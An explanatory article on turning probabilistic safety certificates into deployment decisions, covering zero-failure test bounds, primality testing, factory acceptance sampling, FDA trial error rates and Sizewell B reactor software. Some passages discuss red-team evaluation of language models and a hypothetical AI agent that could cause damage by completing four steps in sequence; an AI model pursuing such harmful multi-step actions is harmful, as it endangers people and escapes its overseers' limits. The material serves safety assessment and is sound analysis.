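# Making deployment decisions from probabilistic safety certificates

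## What a probabilistic safety certificate says and what a decision needs

A probabilistic safety certificate is a statement that a system's failure probability is below a given value, with a given confidence and under listed assumptions. For example, a certificate for reactor shutdown software might give 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands, provided the test demands resembled real ones. Engineers and regulators use such statements when nobody can check every case. Factory inspectors open only a few boxes from a shipment, and AI developers run hundreds or thousands of test prompts before releasing a model.

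The value in the certificate is the failure bound. The recipient usually compares this bound with an acceptance threshold, the value that the evidence must meet for approval. Whether to use the system also depends on how much damage a failure would do, what benefits the system offers, how far the assumptions can be trusted, and how common bad systems are among those submitted for approval. Most of the mathematics is short, but it is hard to keep track of what each probability refers to.

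### Proofs and bounds

The alternative to a bound is a deterministic certificate, which proves that a stated property always holds within a given model of the system and its surroundings. For neural networks, a typical property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives another example from ACAS Xu, a family of networks for preventing mid-air collisions with unmanned aircraft. Verification tools can check how these networks' outputs depend on their inputs. The workshop's participants found such guarantees hard to obtain because the tools scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about which inputs will occur.

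In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) favor a statistical approach. They argue that formal verification already struggles with a few thousand lines of ordinary code and is unlikely to handle networks of millions or billions of neurons. They also doubt that a perfect machine-learning model exists for any real-world task, because failures are so easy to find.

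They define the quantity to bound by weighting every input the system could meet by its chance of turning up in use, then adding up the weights of the inputs that the system gets wrong. The weights come from the operating profile, which is the mix of situations a system meets in use, with their frequencies. The sum is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when it has to act. This probability depends on the operating profile as well as the system. For example, a pedestrian detector that misses 1% of people by day and 10% by night has a failure probability of 1.45% if night driving makes up a twentieth of its use, and 5.5% if it makes up half.

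A bound of this sort depends on assumptions, and so do proofs. In 1976 Gary Miller found a fast deterministic test for whether a number is prime, but its correctness depended on the then-unproved generalized Riemann hypothesis. Its verdicts remained conditional for fifty years, until Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recompiled all of it, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker over them. He also explained why the formal statements mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Any machine-checked proof depends on the same things he checked: the axioms, the checker,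 and a faithful translation of the property into formal terms. A proof about a machine in the physical world also depends on an accurate model of its surroundings, which is usually the weakest of these assumptions.

### Where the probability comes from

A probability in a certificate can come from the checker's own random choices, from the finite number of tests, or from doubt about the assumptions. More checking and testing reduce the first two but may not reduce the third.

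Primality testing is again the clearest example of a checker that uses randomness. Michael Rabin turned Miller's test into a randomized one in 1980, and cryptographic software still relies on it. To test an odd number n, the algorithm writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d with d odd. It picks a random positive base a below n, computes the remainder of aᵈ on division by n, and repeatedly squares the result modulo n. If n is prime, this sequence either starts at 1 or reaches n − 1 within its first s terms, so a sequence that does neither proves that n is composite.

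Consider the Miller–Rabin primality test applied to 91, which is 7 × 13. Because 91 − 1 = 2 × 45, each round checks only whether the base raised to the power 45 is 1 or 90 modulo 91. The number fails with base 3, which gives 27, but passes with base 10, which gives 90. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases. For any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases give a pass, so the probability that it passes k rounds with independent random bases is at most 4⁻ᵏ. This would be a false pass, the approval of an unacceptable candidate. (The opposite error, a false fail, cannot happen here because a prime passes every round.) Forty rounds lower the bound to 2⁻⁸⁰, a usual target in cryptography. The number under test is fixed throughout, so the probability comes only from the random choice of bases.

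Most systems offer no such theorem, and the tester can only try them out. Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. It then survives n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Set that equal to a small number a and solve for p:

failure bound = 1 − a^(1/n)

If the true failure probability were above this value, a clean record would have had a chance below a. The tester therefore states the bound with confidence 1 − a. Turned round, the formula gives the number of tests that a chosen bound requires, all of them without a failure:

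| Failure bound | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to hostile test prompts for language models. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, has a harm rate below 0.57% at 95% confidence. Making the bound ten times smaller takes about ten times as many trials without a failure. Some flight-critical avionics must fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, and showing this at the same confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single unit.

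### Doubt that more testing cannot remove

That derivation depends heavily on the word "independently" and on the unstated premise that the tests resemble real use. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) gives three conditions for the arithmetic to hold: the inputs in the records must have the same distribution as those in future use, earlier runs must not influence later ones, and every failure must be detected. The first condition is strict. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it stops doing its job. A customer whose plant occasionally produces that combination will see failures that are absent from the maker's records, even though the two input distributions agree everywhere else. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did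 not depend on GPS in any way, but the program soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Test sets for AI models can also violate these conditions. Their writers tend to write families of paraphrased prompts, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the rest. Using a standard correction, Kaur shows that 520 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts. A worse problem is that a clean record bounds the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test. If the harmful behaviour occurs on prompts that users send all the time but the test almost never samples, a clean record of any length puts no limit on harm in use.

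The same test record can also support very different claims depending on conditions after release. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that could do damage by completing four steps in order. Testers start it ten times at each step, and it fails all forty times. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the first step, the record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same claim holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment, whatever has happened before, than it was from the testers' prepared starting point. The paper calls this the transport assumption, and the forty trials do not test it.

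Primality testing gives a clear example of an assumption failing while the theorem stays true. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) examined how cryptographic libraries test numbers supplied by an attacker. GNU GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, started its random number generator from the same state every time, so its bases depended only on the number under test. The researchers built a 1,024-bit composite that was certain to pass 15 rounds, the recommended minimum. Four other libraries picked bases from a fixed list of primes, and the researchers built composites that pass any number of rounds in those libraries. The bound of 4⁻ᵏ holds for random bases, but these bases were not random in the sense the theorem requires.

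OpenSSL, which secures much of the web's traffic, did choose its bases at random, but its error bound assumed an operating profile that did not cover numbers chosen by an attacker. *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* (Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, 1993) bounds the chance that a randomly drawn number is composite although it passed every round. Most composites are much easier to catch than the worst ones, so a few rounds are enough for random numbers. For 1,024 bits, the paper's formula puts the chance below 2⁻⁸⁰ after three rounds, whereas the worst case needs forty. OpenSSL set its number of rounds on this basis, which is sound for a program that draws its own candidates. But when an attacker built a 2,048-bit composite, the same routine passed it with probability 1/16 instead of the advertised 2⁻⁸⁰.

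### What 95% confidence means

A certificate's confidence level is how often the certifying procedure gives a true bound over many repetitions, not the chance that the particular system being certified is safe. Many engineers confuse the two, and the mistake matters for decisions. Ladkin, for example, writes that 95% confidence represents a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the property in question.

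Suppose a vendor submits 1,000 systems, each with a true failure probability of 1.1%. An assessor runs 299 tests on each and certifies "below 1%, at 95% confidence" if none fails. About 37 systems will pass by chance. The procedure meets its specification because it issues a false bound for fewer than 5% of the systems tested. Yet all 37 certificates are false, so a buyer who thinks any one of them is 95% likely to be true is mistaken. If another vendor submits 1,000 systems with a failure probability of 0.01%, about 970 will pass and receive certificates with the same wording, all of them true.

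To give the probability that this particular system is safe, the assessor must state a prior belief and update it on the evidence by Bayes' rule. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses this approach openly and treats confidence as a degree of belief. It quotes 4,602 failure-free demands for 99% confidence in a failure probability below 0.001, one fewer than in the table above. An assessor who starts out regarding every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely gets exactly that figure. With that starting belief, the two readings can therefore give nearly the same number. But it is an odd belief to hold about carefully engineered software, since it gives the system only a one in a thousand chance, before any testing, of meeting the requirement.

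### Adding the doubt to the bound

Once confidence is a degree of belief, it can take in doubt about the assumptions as well as the limits of the sample. Bishop and colleagues ask what an assessor may conclude who can state only one thing: a probability of 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. The rest of the assessor's belief could be distributed in any way at all. The expected failure probability is highest if the system fails at a rate of exactly y whenever the assessor is right, and fails every single time whenever the assessor is wrong. That gives

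(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

The formula is severe because it treats x and y alike. Fifteen rounds of the primality test bring the theoretical bound, y, to just under 10⁻⁹. If an assessor is 99% sure that a library implements the test properly, with bases that no attacker can predict, then x is 0.01 and the worst-case expected value is about 1%. Going to forty rounds lowers y to about 10⁻²⁴ but leaves the worst-case expected value at about 1%. The GMP case shows that such doubt has a real basis.

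Software assessors aren't much better off with ordinary failure probabilities either. To claim a failure probability of 10⁻³ this way, an assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that the probability is no higher than 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and unlikely to be of practical use on its own.

Operation without failures improves the worst case. In their example, an assessor is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any operation, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.0105. After only 50 failure-free demands, it drops to 0.00057. A system that always fails would fail the first demand, so a short run without failures rules out the worst possibilities first. The worst-case value can't fall below 0.0005, because the assessor has expressed no belief about anything lower. It can if the assessor also gives some credence to the system being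 entirely free of faults. That might be reasonable for a small program with a formal proof behind it, but not for a neural network if Bensalem and colleagues are right about machine learning.

The 50 demands must represent real use, and someone must notice every failure. Failure-free operation therefore reduces doubt about the system far more readily than doubt about the testing. Even if GMP had correctly sorted a thousand random numbers into primes and composites, a user would have learned nothing about how it would handle a composite prepared by an attacker.

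All this requires a number that assessors may be unable to give. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which deals with structured arguments that an advanced AI model is safe enough for a stated use, reports "very significant difficulties" in obtaining credible figures for confidence in those arguments. It also says there are no known standardised guidelines for developers on how to assess that confidence. If an assessor declines to give a figure, leaving x out of the sum amounts to setting it to zero, which the lack of a figure does not justify.

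### From evidence to a decision

The basic decision rule is to approve a system when its expected harm is below its expected benefit. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) splits expected harm into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. Each factor requires different evidence, and tests of the model provide evidence only about the first.

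Suppose an insurer would save $8 on each claim settled by an AI agent. The agent's failure probability is 0.001, one failure in ten gets past the human check, and each of those costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.001 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $5 per claim, so the insurer should use the agent. But suppose 0.001 is only an upper bound that the assessor is 99% sure of. The worst-case expected failure probability is then 0.011, which raises the expected loss to about $55, and the agent is not worth using. If the assessor can show that the agent would fail on no more than 5% of claims even if the assumptions behind the bound are wrong, the expected loss falls to about $7.50, and the agent is just worth using. In this example, a crude limit on the failure probability when the assumptions are wrong is more useful than a tighter bound for when they hold.

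Srivastava notes that the rule has limitations. A system can cause harm without failing, through misuse or by doing what its designers intended, and some harms have no sensible price and need a separate limit. The same comparison can apply to a single action of an AI system instead of a whole release, if there is a bound on the harm from that action.

The share of approved systems that are unsafe depends on the mix of candidates tested. Suppose 20% of candidates are unsafe, and the test passes 5% of the unsafe ones and fails 10% of the safe ones. These figures are plausible. With a failure-rate threshold of 1%, the 299-test procedure passes a system exactly at the threshold about 5% of the time, and it rejects an acceptable system that fails once in 2,800 demands about 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 200 are unsafe and 10 of them pass, while 720 of the 800 safe ones pass. So 10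 of the 730 approved systems are unsafe, or about 1.4%.

The share of approved systems that are unsafe depends heavily on the share of candidates that are unsafe. With the same test error rates, about 0.1% of approved systems are unsafe if 2% of candidates are, and 18% are if 80% of candidates are. A second test would lower these shares by an amount that depends on whether it misses the same unsafe systems as the first.

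Whether 1.4% is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one needlessly. If it is L times as bad, Kaur's rule is that deployment makes sense when the odds that the model is unsafe, given the evidence, are no higher than 1 to L. In the example, those odds are 10 to 720, or 1 to 72. An operator who considers an unsafe release 50 times as bad as a needless delay should therefore approve a system that has passed. A regulator who sets L at 100, as in Kaur's illustration, should reject the same system on the same test result and ask for further evidence that would bring the odds down to 1 to 100 or lower.

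## Acceptance testing of goods and medicines: setting the two error rates

A test's designer can choose its two error rates, mainly by setting how many items to test and how many failures to tolerate. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to do this for factory goods in the 1920s. Drug regulators later adopted similar error rates, and some researchers have since tried to derive them from how much each kind of error harms patients.

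### Accepting a lot from a sample

*Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) contains the plans that the Bell telephone companies used for their parts. A producer offers a lot, a group of items from a common source. The inspector tests a random sample and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. Otherwise the inspector inspects the rest of the lot and replaces every defective item.

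The US military began using sampling on a large scale during the Second World War. According to *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* (Vandenbemden, 2024), the military's sampling standards arose from the need to test munitions and other goods that testing destroys. Firing every shell to check it would leave none to use, so the buyer of a bad lot has to send it back instead of sorting the good shells from the defective ones. The wartime tables developed into MIL-STD-105. The Defense Department cancelled it in 1995, but civilian versions such as ISO 2859-1 remain in use.

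Suppose an inspector tests 100 items from a large lot and accepts it if at most 2 are defective. If a share p of the lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸

The terms are the chances of finding zero, one and two defects. (A plan that allows no defects keeps only the first term, which leads to the zero-failure formula for AI tests.) A graph of the sum of these terms against p is the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table gives points on the curve for this plan and for two larger ones that allow the same proportion of defects.

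| Defective share of the lot | 100 tested, 2 allowed | 200 tested, 4 allowed | 300 tested, 6 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| 2% | 68% | 63% | 61% |
| 3% | 42% | 28% | 20% |
| 5% | 12% | 3% | 0.7% |

Buyer and producer usually agree on two points of the curve. The acceptable quality limit is the worst average quality that the buyer still regards as acceptable. The rejectable quality level is a quality so poor that the buyer wants lots at that level to fail nearly every time. If these are 1% and 5% defective, the 100-item plan has a producer's risk (the chance of a false fail) of 8% for lots at the first level and a consumer's risk (the chance of a false pass) of 12% for lots at the second.

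The military tables list plans by their acceptable quality limit, a defect rate at which lots usually pass. A buyer could easily misread a limit of 1% as keeping out lots with more than 1% defects, but under the 100-item plan, 42% of lots with 3% defects pass.

Tripling the sample cuts the consumer's risk from 12% to under 1% and the producer's risk from 8% to 3%. It does little to make the outcome more certain for lots with defect rates between the two levels. For example, a lot with 2% defects passes about two times in three under all three plans.

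A buyer can also hold one risk fixed and use extra testing to reduce the other. Dodge and Romig give an example with lots of 1,000 items, in which a lot with 3% defects must have only a 10% chance of passing. Normally, 0.45% of the producer's items are defective. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets the buyer's requirement, but it fails 29% of the producer's ordinary lots. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed fails only 4% of them, and a sample of 325 with six allowed fails fewer than one in a thousand.

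A smaller sample can mean more inspection overall, because every failed lot is inspected in full. On average the inspector checks 340 items per lot with the 75-item plan, 205 with the 170-item plan and 325 with the largest, so Dodge and Romig recommend the 170-item plan. Their method derives the producer's risk from the amount of inspection. It doesn't derive the consumer's risk of 10%, which they call the value "found most useful in practice".

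Sorting the failed lots also guarantees the buyer a certain average quality. Under the 100-item plan, with large lots, on average no more than about 1.4% of the items that reach the buyer are defective, however bad the producer's lots are. If the lots are good, few defective items get through, and if they are terrible, nearly all of them fail and the inspector removes the defective items. The share that reaches the buyer is highest when the producer's lots are about 2.3% defective.

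### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

Testing a fixed number of items wastes effort on lots that are obviously good or bad. Dodge and Romig's double sampling plans reduce the waste by starting with a smaller sample and drawing a second one only if the first is inconclusive. In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, devised a test that lets the inspector decide after every item whether to accept the lot, reject it or keep sampling.

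Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possibilities, here that the lot is 1% defective and that it is 5% defective. The inspector keeps track of how many times more probable the results so far would be at 5% than at 1%. This ratio starts at 1. A defective item multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a sound one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If α is the intended chance of a false fail and β the intended chance of a false pass, the inspector stops at one of two boundaries:

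reject when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α

accept when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α)

With α at 8% and β at 12%, as in the 100-item plan, the boundaries are 11 and about 0.13. Inspectors accept a lot after 50 items without a defect, and each defect postpones acceptance by 40 items. They reject the lot if they find a second defect within the first 21 items or a third within the first 61.

This takes about 74 items on average for a lot with 1% defects and 58 for one with 5%. The error rates are roughly 5% for a false fail and 12% for a false pass. An inspector who uses the fixed plan can also stop at the third defect, which brings the average for 5% lots down to 57. The advantage of Wald's method is therefore with good lots, which it lets the inspector accept early.

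Inspectors have to test the most items when a lot is of middling quality. A lot with 2.5% defects takes about 92 tests on average, and more than a quarter of such lots take over 100. An operator who needs a verdict by a fixed date therefore has to cap the number of tests, which changes the error rates somewhat.

### Tightening inspection after bad lots

A plan for single lots does not use the producer's record, but the military standard and its successors add switching rules that do. Under ISO 2859-1, the inspector moves from normal to tightened inspection when two out of five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and moves back after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting lots until the producer has improved the process. If the producer has a long good record, the inspector can take smaller samples.

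Suppose tightened inspection allows one defect in 100 items instead of two. A producer whose lots are 3% defective has a 90% chance of triggering the switch within the first five lots, compared with 5% for a producer whose lots are 1% defective. After the switch, only 19% of the worse producer's lots pass, down from 42%. The rule is therefore quite strong against a producer who keeps sending mediocre lots, even though it is weak against any one of them.

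Inspection rules also change what producers do. Dodge and Romig reported that their procedures, which make poor quality expensive by requiring full inspections, had led factories to control quality during production. A plan's error rates are calculated for goods of a fixed quality, so they don't include this improvement, which is part of the benefit of inspection.

### Deriving the error rates for a drug from their consequences

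Drug regulators face the same two errors. In a pivotal trial, which is meant to decide approval, patients randomly receive the new drug or a comparison treatment. By convention, an ineffective drug may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, while an effective one usually has an 80% or 90% chance, called the trial's power. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace these numbers to manufacturing. They doubt that the same values can suit both industries, since rejecting a good batch of parts does far less harm than withholding a working drug from dying patients.

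The published version of their analysis, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, replaces the convention with a Bayesian decision analysis. It looks for the trial size and approval threshold that minimise the expected harm to patients. In the working paper, the quantity to minimise is

P(ineffective) × c₁ × (αN + n) + P(effective) × c₂ × (βN + γnN)

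Here α is the chance of approving an ineffective drug, β is the chance of rejecting an effective one, N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial. The harm per patient is c₁ for taking an ineffective drug with side effects and c₂ for going without an effective one. The terms with n represent harm during the trial, when n patients take the ineffective drug or everyone waits longer for the effective one. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ so that each extra patient in each half adds 0.004% of the harm of rejecting an effective drug outright.

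They estimated both harms from US health statistics for 2010. For c₂, they added the year's deaths from a disease to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The same calculation for adverse effects of medical treatment gives a c₁ of 0.07, which they used for every drug. They also assumed that half of all candidate drugs work, and that a working drug shifts the average outcome by an eighth of the standard deviation among patients.

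For pancreatic cancer, missing an effective drug is then about ten times as harmful as approving a useless one. The optimal rule is to approve if the drug beats the comparison treatment by at least 0.59 standard errors, whereas the conventional rule requires 1.96. An ineffective drug would meet the lower threshold 27.9% of the time. The working paper covers 25 diseases, including these:

| Disease | Harm of going untreated (c₂) | Optimal patients per half of the trial | Optimal false-approval rate |
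|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The optimal false-positive rate is above the conventional 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. In the final version, Isakov and colleagues put it at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. If half of all candidates work, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that pass at the higher rate would be useless, compared with about 3% under the conventional rule with 90% power.

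### How far the optimum can be trusted

These optimal rates are much less certain than they look, mainly because they assume that half of all candidates work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the share were 60%, the optimum for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%. The best trial would also shrink, to roughly 700 patients in each half. If only one candidate in ten works, their formulas give an optimum of about 4%. A regulator who is pessimistic about new drugs would therefore stay close to the convention even for a disease this deadly.

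The share of working candidates may also depend on the threshold, because companies may put weaker drugs into trials if approval becomes easier. A commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that large trials are expensive, so companies develop fewer drugs under strict rules. On that view, the analysis underestimates the harm done by caution. The model includes neither effect. The first would favor a stricter threshold and the second a looser one.

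Using the same side-effect harm for every drug is another weak point. If a cancer drug's side effects were five times as harmful as the average that Montazerhodjat and Lo used, the formulas would put the optimum for pancreatic cancer at about 6%. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using data from earlier, smaller trials to set the side-effect harm for each drug. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers would spend on useless drugs.

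The error rates also depend on who judges the harm of each error. A patient with a terminal illness and a company worried about lawsuits will weigh the errors differently. Montazerhodjat and Lo propose that patient representatives estimate the harms for the regulator, which would still make the final decision. Trial designers seldom go this far. *Clinical trial design as a decision problem* (2017) reviews the reasons and describes a compromise in one study, whose designers used the formal calculation for the final decision but ad hoc limits for stopping early.

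None of this justifies 2.5% as a universal threshold. The convention also implies a judgment about relative harms and the share of drugs that work, and it applies the same judgment to prostate and pancreatic cancer. The analysis is a good argument for using different thresholds for different diseases, but a weaker argument for any particular number.

### What the US regulator said in 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved some way towards this approach. Its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, covers trials that combine new data with earlier information. The 2.5% limit remains the default for conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, a company may still calibrate its success criterion to that limit, or it may require a high enough probability that the drug works, given the earlier information and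 the trial data. The third option is to minimise expected loss, with separate losses for approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one, much as Isakov and colleagues do.

The second option limits the share of successful drugs that are ineffective, instead of the share of ineffective drugs that succeed. The result depends on the starting belief, so FDA wants companies to set and justify that belief before the trial and to simulate what happens if the data contradict it. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's description of this starting point as pre-study information instead of subjective belief. That description is fair if the information comes from earlier trials of the same drug, as it did for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that FDA approved in 2022.

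In February two senior officials announced a larger change. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, wrote that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial instead of two, plus confirmatory evidence such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. They acknowledged that a second trial lowers the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But a second trial also adds false fails. If each trial has 90% power, 90% of effective drugs succeed in one trial and 81% succeed in both.

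A successful trial with 90% power and a 2.5% error rate multiplies the odds that a drug works by 0.9/0.025 = 36. Confirmatory evidence would have to multiply the odds by about as much to replace the second trial without lowering the standard. Prasad and Makary argue that modern biology often provides strong evidence, but they don't quantify its strength. They also note that bad design can make the results of several trials in a row misleading, for example if all of them compare the drug with an outdated treatment. The figure of 6 in 10,000 assumes that the trials' errors are independent, so it doesn't hold when there is a common-cause failure like this.

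The announcement changed practice less than it might seem, because the most common number of studies behind a new drug's approval had already fallen to one in 2017 (Kaplan, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). It also may not stand in its original form, since RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the agency had backtracked on policies Makary issued in journal articles.

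The agency's draft guidance of June 2026, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, is not binding, but it provides for approval based on one trial. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two routes. A company with an ordinary successful trial needs strong confirmation, generally from trials of related drugs or diseases. If the trial is itself "highly persuasive", early-phase results may be enough confirmation. The agency may also accept more uncertainty for life-threatening diseases, which agrees in direction with Isakov and colleagues, but it leaves the amount to scientific judgment.

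### One AI model instead of many lots

An AI developer could copy any of these plans by treating test prompts as the items and harmful answers as the defects. The arithmetic would still hold if the prompts were a random sample of real use. But much of the protection in a factory comes from the stream of similar lots, which a single AI model doesn't have.

Dodge and Romig designed their tables for more or less continuous production, and switching rules need a run of comparable lots to work. A developer releases far fewer models, and each may differ from the last in its abilities as well as its faults, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. The guarantee about average quality also fails, because it relies on sorting the failed lots, and nobody can replace a failed model's bad answers one by one. The developer can retrain it, but that produces a different model, which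 needs its own test.

A false pass also has different consequences for an AI model than for manufactured goods. If a buyer wrongly accepts 1,000 fuses of which 5% are defective, 50 bad fuses go into use, and the next lot gets a fresh inspection. If a regulator wrongly accepts an AI model, the developer can run copies of it for every customer, all with the same fault. A buyer who judges hundreds of lots can expect the losses from false passes to average out, but a regulator judging a single widely used model can't, because there is either no loss or a loss everywhere the model is used.

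Drug approval is a closer comparison, since one decision also affects every patient who takes the drug. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the optimal false-approval rate hardly depends on the number of patients once more than 200,000 people have the disease. Wider use multiplies the harm from a wrong approval and the harm from a wrong rejection by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. By the same reasoning, having many users doesn't by itself justify a stricter ratio of error rates for an AI model. A stricter ratio makes sense if the harm is irreversible or grows faster than the number of users, for instance because all copies fail together and leave no working alternative.

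AI models also differ from drugs in who bears the harm. The patients who might take a useless drug are largely the same people who might miss out on an effective one, so a regulator can ask them how they would trade one risk against the other. An AI model that helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers harms people who may never have used it, so its users can't decide for them what false-pass rate is acceptable.

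## Reactor protection software at Sizewell B: a claim from tests without failure

A regulator approving the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor also judges a single product and can't average over many similar lots. Identical copies of a program share every fault, so installing several doesn't protect against a mistake in the code. Britain's nuclear inspectors faced this decision at Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that started up in 1995. Part of the evidence was that the software never failed in a run of 5,000 simulated emergencies.

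### A computer with a simpler backup

A protection system monitors measurements such as temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux, and shuts down ("trips") the reactor when they indicate a fault. Sizewell B has two protection systems. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the designers meant the computer-based primary system to protect against all faults. The secondary system uses no computers and covers only the more likely faults.

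*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the reliability figures. The two systems together were allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million (10⁻⁷). The designers typically split this into 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently. If one in a hundred primary failures had a cause that also disabled the backup, both would fail on about one demand in 100,000, a hundred times too often. The safety argument therefore relied on the backup being simple hardware. ONR still expects a simple hardware backup when a plant needs higher reliability than a single computer system can offer, because there is no agreed way to show that two complex computer systems will fail on different demands.

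The primary system works alone against the rarer faults, which can be acceptable because they occur so seldom. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system misses one demand in 1,000, the combination occurs once in ten million years. But the one-in-1,000 figure then depends entirely on the software and its tests.

### What 5,000 clean tests support

Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the final version of the primary system went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe the plan for dynamic testing, which used a representative set of the equipment and a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates.

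The zero-failure formula requires only 4,603 tests for this claim, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ is just under 0.01. The other 397 tests lower the failure bound slightly, to 0.00092 at the same confidence, or raise the confidence in the 0.001 bound to 99.3%.

The campaign can also reject good software. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has a 39% chance of failing at least one of the 5,000 tests. To reduce this chance to about 5%, the developer would have to build a program that fails only once in 100,000 demands, which is far better than the tests can show.

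### When the assumptions break

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lists five assumptions for this kind of calculation. Three are Ladkin's conditions: realistic test demands, independent runs and detection of every failure. The other two are that there are more than 100 tests and that none fails.

To make the demands realistic, engineers have to list the events that could require a trip, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, estimate how often each occurs, and simulate how the plant's measurements would change. Suppose the software misses a fifth of the demands caused by one kind of pump failure, and this failure causes 1% of real demands. The true failure probability is then 0.002, twice the limit. With the right operating profile, the software would almost certainly fail the campaign. But if the engineers think the pump failure is a hundred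 times rarer than it is, the software has a 90% chance of passing all 5,000 tests.

Even a perfectly realistic sample of demands at Sizewell B would include few rare faults. If the reactor needs to trip about once a year, a fault expected once in 10,000 years accounts for one demand in 10,000, and a sample of 5,000 would more likely than not leave it out. If all the faults that only the primary system covers made up 1% of demands, the sample would contain about 50 of them, and 50 failure-free tests bound the probability of failure on those faults at only 8.8% with 99% confidence. An average of 10⁻³ over all demands therefore does not establish 10⁻³ for the faults that have no backup, which would require several thousand failure-free tests on those faults alone.

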